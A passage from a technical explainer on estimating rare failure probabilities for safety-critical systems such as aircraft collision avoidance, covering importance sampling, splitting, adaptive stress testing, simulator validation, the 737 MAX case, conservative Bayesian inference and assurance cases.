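A gust of 5 has a weight of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ and a gust of 6 has a weight of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, while gusts below 5 add nothing because the system survives them. The number of runs needed depends on how much these contributions vary. The average of their squares is 5.5 × 10⁻¹³, which is e²⁵ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 10. This equals 6.7p², so the variance of a single run's contribution is 5.7p². For a standard error of 10% of p, the tester needs 5.7 / 0.1², or about 570 runs, while direct sampling needs about 600,000 times as many.

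The ideal B would produce only failures, in the same proportions as under D. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give the exact answer. Calculating the weights requires knowing p, so nobody can use this distribution, but engineers can try to approximate it.

### Learning where to sample

In the gust example it was obvious where to centre the curve. With a real controller, nobody knows beforehand which combinations of speed, height and turn rate are dangerous. The *cross-entropy method* learns a sampling distribution from the simulations themselves. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, give these steps:

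1. Simulate a batch of runs, for example 1,000, starting with the operating distribution.
2. Rank the runs by how close they came to failure, and keep the worst 10%.
3. Fit a new sampling distribution to those runs, using the weights to correct for how the computer drew them.
4. Repeat with the new distribution until at least 10% of the runs fail. Fit the distribution once more to these failures, then draw a larger, fresh sample from it for the estimate.

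The fitting in step 3 minimises cross-entropy, a measure of distance from the ideal distribution. For a normal curve with a fixed width, this means centring the curve on the weighted average of the runs kept. In the gust example, the centre would be near 5.19, the average size of a gust above 5.

Kroese and colleagues try the method on a project with ten activities of random length, each lasting one day on average, and estimate the probability that the project takes more than 20 days. They first ran five batches of 100,000 runs. The slowest 10% of runs in the first batch took more than 7.05 days, and that threshold rose to 11.1, 14.7 and 17.9 days in the next three batches and reached 20 in the fifth. A final million runs gave a probability of 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ with an error of 2%. A million direct runs gave 3 × 10⁻⁶ with an error of 60%, since only about three of them could have exceeded 20 days.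 Direct sampling would need about 1.5 billion runs for a 2% error.

Ranking runs requires a graded result, such as the distance by which two aircraft miss each other. If a simulator reports only "pass" or "fail", the method can't rank the runs until some of them fail. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) instead fits a statistical model that predicts where the failures are, and uses its predictions to choose the next simulations.

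### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

*Splitting* leaves the operating distribution alone and approaches the failure in stages. If a run has to pass levels 1, 2 and so on up to k before it fails, then

p = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | level k).

For two aircraft, the levels could be separations of 2,000, 1,000 and 500 feet. The computer simulates many encounters and saves the state of each one when the separation falls below 2,000 feet. It then starts new runs from the saved states with new random numbers, counts how many fall below 1,000 feet, and repeats the process for 500 feet. The method works with any simulator that can save and restore its state, and it doesn't require calculating weights.

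In the gust example, the levels are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75 standard deviations. A tenth of all gusts exceed the first level, and a tenth of the gusts above each level exceed the next. About 29% of the gusts above 4.75 also exceed 5, so p is 0.1⁶ × 0.29, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Each factor is easy to estimate, but the errors add up. If all the runs were independent, a total error of 10% would take about 40,000 runs, which is far fewer than 350 million but far more than 570. In practice the error is larger because runs that start from the same saved state are similar.

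A gust is represented by a single number, so there is no half-finished run to restart. *Subset simulation* handles such cases by making small random changes to the values that passed a level and rejecting any change that falls back below it. A further acceptance rule keeps the remaining values in the same relative proportions as in the operating distribution. *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (2016) applies the method to pairs of aircraft.

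### NASA's accelerated simulation

Thipphavong's *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept* uses conditional probabilities to speed up a NASA study of a proposed air-traffic system. A program on the ground would replace human controllers in keeping aircraft apart, and a simpler program would take over in the last three minutes before a conflict. TCAS and the pilots' eyesight would remain as the last two safeguards.

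Thipphavong grouped the components into six functions and found five combinations of failures that lead to an NMAC. In one, the ground system cannot locate an aircraft, and TCAS and the pilots then fail to prevent the NMAC. The first simulation estimates how often an aircraft cannot be located and saves those cases. The next starts from randomly chosen saved cases and estimates how often TCAS and the pilots fail. The two failures are linked because a broken transponder both hides the aircraft from the ground system and disables TCAS. Starting from saved cases preserves this link, which multiplying the two overall failure rates would miss. Nine such simulations covered all five combinations.

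| | Standard simulation, 10 billion trials | Accelerated simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 15.7 hours | 63 minutes |
| Probability of an NMAC | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Probability of a collision | 8.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Average time between NMACs | 96 years | 87 years |

The accelerated method was about 15 times faster than standard simulation, and its risk estimates differed by about 10%. Thipphavong gives no confidence intervals, but the difference could be due to chance. The standard simulation produced 262 near mid-air collisions, which implies a sampling error of about 6%. Some stages of the accelerated simulation may have relied on little more than 100 failures, which implies an error of about 10%.

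The shorter running time made it practical to vary the assumptions. Cases in which an aircraft could not be located accounted for 93% of the risk, so the result depends heavily on how often transponders fail. If they fail a hundred times as often as assumed, the average time between NMACs falls from 87 years to 3.

It also falls to 45 years if each check for conflicts is only 20% more likely to miss one. This is probably because the system checks every 30 seconds during the last eight minutes, so a conflict goes undetected only if about 16 checks in a row miss it. If the misses are independent, making each one 20% more likely multiplies the chance of this by 1.2¹⁶, or about 18. If a conflict missed by one check is likely to be missed by the next, the risk is higher than either simulation indicates.

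### How the estimates go wrong

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate with a small calculated error. Suppose the system in the gust example also fails when the gust is more than five standard deviations *below* average, which doubles the true failure probability to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. If a tester still draws gusts from the curve centred at 5, the chance of drawing one below −5 is about 10⁻²³ per run, so in practice the estimate stays at 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and its calculated error stays at 10%. The method is still correct on average in theory, because the gusts it almost never draws would each have a weight of at least 10¹⁶.

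The cross-entropy method can cause this problem by itself. Owen gives an example with two independent normal variables, where the system fails if either exceeds 6, so failures lie in two separate regions. Over ten rounds of 1,000 runs, the sampling distribution moved towards only one of them, and the method underestimated the failure probability by about half.

An estimate can also depend on a handful of runs with very large weights. Another of Owen's examples estimates how often a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. Owen first made every task four times as long on average, and one of the 10,000 runs then had 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked much better. With 200,000 runs, the estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with an error of about 1%, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with direct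 sampling.

This problem gets worse with more random variables, because a run's weight is the product of one factor per variable. If a tester shifts the wind by one standard deviation in each second of a 40-second encounter, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of √40, or 6.3. A run whose log weight is one standard deviation above the median has more than 500 times the weight of a typical run. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that, for a general quantity, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the divergence between the two distributions. Here it would be about e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. A distribution that closely matches the failures can need far fewer runs, as the gust example shows, but is harder to find with many variables.

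Kroese and colleagues report a case with 80 variables in which the calculated error was misleading. The true probability was 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸, but a typical cross-entropy estimate was 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with a stated error of 30%, more than five standard errors too low. When they fitted the sampling distribution directly to simulated failures, without the intermediate levels, they got 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with an error of 1%.

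### Checking an estimate

The usual check for dominant weights is the *effective sample size*,

(Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size equals the number of runs if all the weights are the same, and it is close to 1 if a single run dominates. In Owen's first attempt at the software project, it was 4.9 out of 10,000. For a failure probability, the sums should include only the runs that failed. In the gust example, about 285 of the 570 runs fail, and they have an effective sample size of about 85. If the tester also includes the runs that didn't fail, a few harmless gusts with huge weights make a good estimate look worthless.

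The effective sample size can be high even when the sampling missed a failure region, because it is calculated only from the runs that the tester drew. In the example with failures on both sides, it would still be about 85. Repeating the whole procedure from different starting distributions can help if the tester compares the locations of the failures as well as the estimates. In Owen's example with two regions, some repetitions would end in one region and some in the other, but all would give about the same wrong probability.

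Testers can also make the failure easier to reach and compare the importance sampling estimate with direct sampling. If they lower the limit for gusts from five standard deviations to three, the failure probability with both sides included is 0.0027, and 37,000 direct runs estimate it to within 10%. Importance sampling centred at 3 gives half that probability, so the tester knows it is missing some failures. The check will not reveal a missing region that contributes almost nothing at three standard deviations but matters at five.

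Once testers know of several failure regions, they can draw from a *mixture* with one component for each. If half the gusts come from a curve centred at 5 and half from one centred at −5, the same 570 runs estimate the full probability to within 10%. Owen also recommends a *defensive mixture*, which draws some of the runs from the operating distribution. If a tenth of the runs come from there, no weight can exceed 10.

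Recent methods try to build such mixtures automatically. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) introduces one that adapts several sampling distributions at once. In the paper's numerical examples, the method's advantage over two competing methods grew as failures became rarer and the number of variables increased. But the lowest failure probability in those examples was 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times higher than 10⁻⁹.

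The ordinary standard error is reliable only when the sample is large enough, and it is hard to know how large that is when the weights are very uneven. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses this problem with an estimator whose guarantee holds for a finite number of runs.

### Adaptive stress testing

Designers who want to fix a system need examples of failures more than they need a probability. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Lee and colleagues applied it to prototypes of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. In their simulations, a search program plays against the system by choosing the random events, such as when each aircraft turns or starts to descend.

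ACAS X came as a finished program, so the search could not read or set its internal state. The search controlled only the *seed*, the number that starts the simulator's random-number generator, and chose a new one for each second of the encounter. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same flight, so the search could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds from the beginning, and engineers can reproduce any failure it finds.

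The search receives a reward for each flight:

- In every second before the end, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the random event.
- If the flight ends in an NMAC, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the flight ends without one, it loses points equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If two independent events have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the logarithms are about −0.7 and −2.3, and their sum of −3.0 is the logarithm of 0.05, the probability that both occur. The most probable flight that ends in an NMAC therefore has the highest reward among such flights. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues originally defined a reward of minus infinity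 for every flight without an NMAC, which doesn't distinguish a narrow miss from a wide one.

To choose the seeds, the program uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method known from computer Go. It builds a tree in which each branch is a seed it has tried. In each round, the program

1. follows the branches from the start, at each point choosing the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / m), where Q is the average reward after that seed, N the number of visits to this point, m the number of times it has tried the seed, and c a constant
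2. adds a new point to the tree when it reaches a state it has not visited before
3. completes the flight with random seeds
4. uses the total reward to update Q for every seed along the way.

The square root is large for seeds that the program has rarely tried, so the program doesn't settle too early on the first promising flight. There are far too many possible seeds to try them all, so another rule limits how many the program may try at each point. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, the limit is about 25 seeds after 100 visits to a point.

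The search found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 rounds for each encounter, and in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Direct sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters in the same computing time. Several of the NMACs happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so one aircraft began its climb from below the other. In others, a pilot first manoeuvred against the advisory, or an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated towards the other just as they were about to pass.

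The most useful finding was a failure involving three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. ACAS X then gave all three the same vertical rate to fly, so they converged without gaining separation in height. The developers already knew about this problem, which also affected TCAS, and were working on it.

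Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the search when one system failed and the other succeeded. Out of 2,700 encounters, they found 10 in which ACAS X could have a near mid-air collision (NMAC) that TCAS avoided, and 22 in which the reverse was true. This agrees with other evidence that ACAS X is safer, but the counts also depend on how easily the search can find each system's failures.

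### Why a search gives no probability

The 18 NMACs in 100 encounters do not mean that ACAS X fails 18% of the time, because the search chose random events that would cause NMACs, and the encounter model had already picked starting positions likely to lead to one. The probability of the most likely failure can also be far lower than the total probability of failure. If one flight path to a failure has a probability of 10⁻⁹, and 10,000 others have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ each, the total is about 10⁻⁶.

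When a search finds no failure, as in the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues say it remains uncertain whether one is possible. The zero-failure rule from the previous section does not apply, because it requires independent runs from the operating distribution, and each run in a search depends on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a programming error causes one failure in 1,000 encounters, always after a harmless-looking turn. Three thousand random runs would have a 95% chance of revealing it. A search guided by miss distance might simulate 100,000 encounters in which the aircraft already pass close together, without ever including that turn.

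*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, also notes that neither estimation nor stress testing necessarily covers all possible scenarios, so neither gives a guarantee. Searches can still find failures that random testing misses. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of adaptive stress testing on a commercial self-driving truck system, along with a newer method that trains a generative model to produce failures. Both methods found failures where random testing found none. The study then looked for patterns of sensor noise shared by the failures, which help engineers understand the cause better than a list of individual failures does.

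*Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) also proposes using the failures found by a search to choose where to sample. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of those kinds of failure, but any kinds the search missed need a separate upper limit. Suppose the known kinds have a total probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸, and 3 million ordinary random runs reveal no others. The unknown kinds could still have a total probability of up to 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. Unless engineers can rule them out by proof or exhaustive checking, the tests only support a claim that the failure probability is below about 10⁻⁶, which is fifty times the estimate for the known kinds.

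## Testing the simulator and combining the evidence

Better sampling methods and more computers reduce only the random error in an estimate. Suppose a collision-avoidance system fails in three encounters per million in reality but only one per million in simulation, because the simulated pilots react better than real ones. After 100 million runs, engineers have about 100 failures and a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.2 per million. After 10 billion runs, the interval runs from 0.98 to 1.02. The second interval is ten times narrower, but both exclude the true rate. Only measurements of real aircraft, sensors and pilots can reveal this kind of difference between the simulation and reality.

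### Measuring the simulator's error

Engineers can test a simulator part by part. The performance standards for collision-avoidance systems require altimeter error to stay within 135 feet at sea level and 285 feet at 40,000 feet, 99.7% of the time. Most studies use a standard pilot model from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), in which every pilot reacts to a first advisory after five seconds and then usually accelerates at a quarter of g. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) compares this model with recordings of 79 advisories from four European airlines. The average delay was close to five seconds, but the standard deviation was about 1.5 seconds, and most pilots accelerated less than the model assumes.

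A part of the simulator that is right on average can still distort the result. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, let the delay and acceleration vary around their standard values. In encounters where aircraft turned but kept a steady vertical speed, NMACs became about 13% more frequent with TCAS and six times as frequent with ACAS Xa. Engineers therefore also need to compare whole models with real flights.

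Hu and Seiler, in *Certification Analysis for a Model-Based UAV Fault Detection System*, did this for a 1.9-kilogram drone. Its fault detector compares the measured roll rate with the rate that a model of the aircraft predicts, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. Directly checking a false-alarm probability of about 1% per hour would take at least a thousand one-hour flights. But the drone can stay up for only about 20 minutes, and Hu and Seiler had six fault-free test flights of 20 seconds each.

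Hu and Seiler fitted a model of the random errors to one flight and used the other five to check the calculated probability of a false alarm within five consecutive measurements, or a tenth of a second. A model that is wrong over a tenth of a second is unlikely to be right over an hour. At low thresholds, the calculated probability matched the flight data. At high thresholds, false alarms were more frequent than calculated, because large errors occurred more often than under a normal curve. They suspect that aggressive banking during the flights caused this. Hu has since noted that a theorem behind their calculation does not hold in general, but comparing the errors directly with a normal curve also shows too many large ones.

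The five flights provided only 500 usable groups of measurements, so Hu and Seiler could not check any probability below 1 in 500. For rarer events, flight data can only test the assumptions behind a calculation, such as the normal curve assumed here.

Regulators of driverless cars now require checks on simulators. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for such vehicles on 24 June 2026. Test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment, put to the same session, that requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission had also proposed that when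 assessors use virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims, the tests should stay within what the toolchain can do. An older UN rule on electronic stability control, quoted in Dueser's *Development and Homologation of Automated Driving in the Virtual World* (2019), requires the simulation to be compared with manoeuvres in a real vehicle.

The more strongly a part of the simulator affects the failure probability, the more accurate it has to be. Engineers measure this effect with *sensitivity analysis*, changing one assumption at a time and running the simulation again.

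### What sensor errors change

Stroeve's study is a sensitivity analysis of this kind. It also tests a shortcut used in earlier validation studies, including EUROCONTROL's study of ACAS Xa. Those studies simulated each encounter once with perfect sensors and allowed for altimeter errors afterwards. At 12,000 feet, each altimeter's error has a standard deviation of about 54 feet, so the error in the height difference has a standard deviation of 54 × √2, or about 76 feet. If the simulated aircraft pass 300 feet apart vertically, there is about a 0.4% chance that the real vertical separation is below 100 feet, so the encounter counts as 0.004 of an NMAC. If they pass at the same height, it counts as 0.81.

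The shortcut works only if an altimeter error changes nothing but the final separation. In the closed loop, however, sensor errors can also change the advisory. In one of Stroeve's encounters, only one of the two pilots responds to TCAS. In one run, TCAS advises this pilot to level off and then climb, and the aircraft pass 1,380 feet apart. In another run, with slightly different sensor errors, TCAS advises the same pilot to keep descending and then descend faster, and the aircraft pass 53 feet apart. Thirteen of 20 such runs ended in an NMAC. The shortcut, applied to the run that ended 1,380 feet apart, would add practically nothing to the NMAC count.

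Stroeve instead drew the errors at random during the simulation, using 50,000 encounters of each type and running each encounter 20 times. Without an avoidance system, every encounter would have been an NMAC. The table shows how many NMACs remain per 10,000 encounters, with altimeter errors only and standard pilots.

| Aircraft movements | System | Conventional estimate | Errors simulated | Conventional estimate too low by |
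|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | TCAS II | 19.6 | 20.7 | 5.3% |
| Turns | ACAS Xa | 0.40 | 0.66 | 38.8% |
| Changes in vertical speed | TCAS II | 16.3 | 17.6 | 7.4% |
| Changes in vertical speed | ACAS Xa | 13.2 | 15.9 | 17.0% |
| Both | TCAS II | 36.5 | 38.6 | 5.4% |
| Both | ACAS Xa | 36.6 | 40.4 | 9.4% |

When the aircraft flew straight, almost no NMACs remained by either method. The largest percentage in the table is the least certain because it rests on 66 NMACs in a million runs. Each encounter was run 20 times, so these NMACs could come from as few as four encounters. But the conventional estimate is too low in every row, and the bias is larger for ACAS Xa in all three types of encounter.

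In encounters with both kinds of movement, the choice of which errors to simulate even determines which system looks safer. ACAS Xa and TCAS tie under the conventional method. With simulated altimeter errors, ACAS Xa had about 5% more NMACs than TCAS, but when Stroeve also simulated errors in distance and bearing, ACAS Xa had 13% fewer.

Stroeve suggests that the bias may be larger because the designers of ACAS Xa tuned it using conventional estimates, so it performs best under the conventional method's simplifications. This is a guess, but it is a good reason for validators not to reuse the designers' models. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues (2020) argue in *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* that validation needs its own, more complete models of sensors and pilots.

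### What pilots change

Pilot behavior made a much larger difference than sensor errors. Stroeve replaced the standard pilots with three other kinds, all with variable delays and accelerations. The first kind always responds. The second ignores the first advisory with a probability of 10% but may follow a later one. The third, "stubborn" pilots, are equally likely to ignore the first advisory, but if they do, they ignore all later ones. The table gives NMACs per 10,000 encounters for TCAS II and then ACAS Xa, now with all sensor errors.

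| Aircraft movements | Standard pilots | Always respond, with variation | May follow a later advisory | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.01 / 0 | 0.18 / 0 | 12 / 14 | 111 / 103 |
| Turns | 21 / 0.5 | 23 / 2.8 | 39 / 31 | 134 / 119 |
| Changes in vertical speed | 18 / 16 | 23 / 21 | 47 / 43 | 163 / 154 |
| Both | 39 / 34 | 46 / 49 | 76 / 95 | 195 / 211 |

In the last row, stubborn pilots add 156 NMACs to the TCAS figure, while all the sensor errors together add about 8. The two systems never differ by more than about 20.

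About 100 of the NMACs in each entry of the last column occur because both pilots ignore their advisories, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of encounters. The conventional calculation leaves these out because it takes a weighted average of just two simulations, one in which both pilots respond and one in which only one does. For straight flight with TCAS, this gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 48, or about 5 NMACs per 10,000 encounters, less than a twentieth of Stroeve's 111.

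Nobody knows exactly how often pilots ignore advisories. The 10% figure agrees with European radar data and with a survey of 3,800 pilots, but at 20 large American airports pilots followed only 62% of the advisories to climb or descend. If each of the two pilots in an encounter had a 38% chance of ignoring an advisory, independently of the other, both would ignore theirs in 14% of encounters. That probably overstates the danger, because pilots sometimes ignore an advisory when they can see the other aircraft, which was the most common reason given in the survey.

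A late response can also be worse than none. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* describes two descending aircraft that pass 659 feet apart if both pilots respond normally and 450 feet apart if the second pilot does nothing. If the second pilot responds slowly, ACAS Xa issues an instruction to descend just after that pilot's aircraft has begun to level off, and the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Engineers therefore can't cover the range of human behaviour by simulating only pilots who respond perfectly and pilots who don't respond at all.

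The exact percentages in the 2023 study don't apply to any real airspace, because Stroeve drew the encounters from uniform distributions, all around 12,000 feet, and used a development version of ACAS Xa. The more realistic method is still practical. Running 50,000 encounters 20 times each took between three and seven hours on one eight-core computer.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A formal safety assessment can miss a wrong assumption about pilots. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. False sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly soon after take-off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

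Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake and classed the effect as "major", assuming that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counteract it. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would fail to recover, it would have had to class the condition as catastrophic, which carries a limit 10,000 times stricter and bans any single failure that could cause the condition. MCAS could not have met the single-failure requirement because it relied on one sensor.

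Boeing tested the assumption in a flight simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests had reproduced the movement of the tail without the sensor failure that would cause it. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to make sense of several alarms at once. Repeating the same test with more pilots would not have revealed this problem. A US House committee later reported that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

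Even a realistic test would have fallen far short of demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Suppose the sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours. To reach 10⁻⁹, no more than one crew in 10,000 may fail to recover. If 30 crews all recover in a simulator, the zero-failure rule supports only the claim that fewer than about one in ten would fail, which puts the combined rate below about 10⁻⁶ per hour.

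### Adding doubt to the figure

Validation never removes all doubt about a simulator, so engineers have to include the remaining doubt in the final figure. Let d be the probability that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Then

P(failure) = (1 − d) × P(failure if the model is right) + d × P(failure if the model is wrong).

Suppose simulation gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. If a wrong model means certain failure, the bound is 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³, or about 10⁻³. If a wrong model means a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, the bound is 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵, or about 10⁻⁸. More simulation can reduce only the 10⁻⁹, which is the smaller term in both cases.

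Assuming certain failure is usually too pessimistic. TCAS, for example, leaves about six times as much risk in service as in EUROCONTROL's simulation, which is far from certain failure. The assumption of 10⁻⁵, however, needs evidence from outside the simulator, such as 300,000 flight hours without a failure on a closely similar system, which would support it with 95% confidence.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

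Experience from real operation can also reduce doubt about the model. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate by how much, but it requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which few engineers could justify. The choice of prior can largely determine the answer, as in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 calculation.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed the method now known as *conservative Bayesian inference* in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only a partial belief rather than a full prior, for example 99.9% confidence that the failure probability p is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. The calculation then uses the prior that fits this belief and gives the worst result.

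Before any operation, the worst prior puts the remaining 0.1% on p = 1, which gives the same bound of 10⁻³ as before. After n hours without a failure, p = 1 is impossible. A system with a high p would probably have failed by now, and one with a very low p adds little risk, so the worst value lies in between. The doubt contributes about

d × p × e^(−np),

which is largest when p = 1/n. The probability of a failure in the next hour is therefore at most about 10⁻⁹ + 0.37 × d/n.

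| Hours of real operation without a failure | Bound for the next hour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100,000 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 million | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Simulated hours do not count here, because the doubt is about the simulator. The improvement is also much smaller for long periods of operation. A system that fails on average once in 150,000 hours would almost certainly survive a 1,000-hour test and almost certainly fail within the next million hours. So after such a test, the doubt can still add nearly 10⁻³ to the probability of a failure in the next million hours.

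### The probability that a component is free of faults

For long periods of operation, confidence that a component has no design faults is more useful, because a component without them never fails through its design. Nobody can be certain that a component has none, but a proof about a small program might justify 99.9% confidence. The probability that a design fault ever causes a failure is then at most 10⁻³.

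Littlewood and Rushby (2012) use this probability in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems…*. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident alone. Channel A is complex and fails on a random demand with probability a, which engineers estimate by testing. Channel B is simple enough to verify thoroughly and has a probability b of containing any fault. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it contains a fault, so

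P(system fails on a demand) ≤ a × b.

With a = 10⁻⁴ and b = 10⁻³, the bound is 10⁻⁷.

Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that it is wrong to multiply the failure probabilities of two programs. Littlewood and Rushby multiply one program's failure probability by the probability that the other, B, contains a fault. Whether B contains a fault is settled before a demand arrives, so it doesn't depend on how hard that demand is.

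The values of a and b are uncertain, and the same mistake could make both too low. For example, both channels could fail together if both teams worked from the same wrong specification. One way to allow for this is to assign a probability C to the case where both channels are certain to fail, which changes the bound to C + (1 − C) × a × b. If C is 10⁻⁵, the bound rises to about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times a × b. A proof that B meets its specification doesn't reduce C if the error is in the specification.

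### The assurance case

An *assurance case*, or safety case, is a written argument that divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The UN rules for driverless vehicles require one. GlobalAutoRegs lists virtual, track and real-world tests among the rules' requirements, along with monitoring after deployment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft relied on this kind of assurance rather than on explicit performance metrics. In aviation, the case also has to support a number. For a collision-avoidance system, it could look like this:

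| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The program on board follows its specification | Proof about the code, tests on the flight computer | Whether the specification is safe |
| The specified advisories prevent NMACs, within stated limits on pilots and intruders | Exhaustive checking, model checking, hybrid-system proof | How often real aircraft exceed the limits |
| The average failure probability in simulation is below the target | Random simulation with a confidence bound | Whether the simulator and encounter model are accurate |
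| Simulated aircraft, sensors and pilots match real ones to within a stated error | Component tests, flight tests, recorded pilot responses | Behaviour in rare conditions |
| Real encounters resemble the encounter model | Radar data, service monitoring | Future changes in traffic |
| No overlooked hazard makes the system much less safe than calculated | Service monitoring | Hazards too rare to have appeared yet |

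If the main claim depends on six supporting claims, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as six in a thousand. A second kind of evidence for the same claim reduces the doubt only if it is at least partly independent of the first. Engineers can't validate a simulator with the same flights they used to tune it, so Hu and Seiler kept five of their six flights for validation.

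The written argument in a safety case can be wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. People writing a safety case can guard against such errors by stating in advance what result would disprove each claim. For the 737 MAX, one such result would have been a pilot taking ten seconds to respond.

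Service monitoring covers the real system in real traffic. It can test the safety case's assumptions much sooner than it could confirm a rate of 10⁻⁹, which would take impractically long. In the core of European airspace, pilots receive a collision-avoidance advisory about once every 7,259 flight hours, according to figures cited by Stroeve, so a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would record nearly 1,400 of them. If the safety case assumes that pilots ignore 10% of advisories and the true share is 15%, engineers would expect 138 ignored advisories in the first year and find about 207. The standard deviation of that count is only about 11, so one year of data would show that the assumption is wrong.

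## Neural controllers with a few bounded inputs

Random simulation uses only the controller's inputs and outputs. The simulator supplies measurements, receives advisories and counts near mid-air collisions (NMACs), so the zero-failure rule applies to a neural network just as it does to a table. A network trained to copy a collision-avoidance table also meets the four conditions for supporting a failure rate about as well as the table does. It has the same few inputs with the same limits, and the table gives the correct advisory for every grid state. The other two conditions concern the traffic and the aircraft, which stay the same when the network replaces the table.

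Checking every state is harder for a network than for a table. An engineer can go through a table entry by entry, but a network computes its advisory from thousands of numbers that have no individual meaning. The advisory can be right at two neighbouring grid points and wrong somewhere between them.

### Why engineers wanted networks

The reason was that the tables needed too much memory. According to Christensen and colleagues, the raw calculation behind ACAS X produces hundreds of gigabytes of data. The horizontal table for ACAS Xu still takes up more than 2 gigabytes after engineers thinned it by a factor of about 180. A flight computer would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory to run it, but a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes.

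The tables are so large because they store a score for every advisory in every state, not just the best one. A network can learn to reproduce those scores. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to the table's. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) reports that replacing the table with a network cut storage by a factor of 1,000, with similar performance in simulation. Decision trees, which are easier to check, needed much more storage than the network and performed worse.

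### Fuel gauges

Engineers had faced the same checking problem with aircraft fuel gauges, where a network estimates the mass of fuel from several sensor readings. A 2003 survey concluded that neural networks did not fit existing methods for developing and certifying software, according to the blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016). Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who worked on fuel systems at the aircraft supplier Goodrich, was already looking for ways to make them fit. His paper *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (2001) presented a deterministic method for verifying the accuracy of networks trained to approximate another function.

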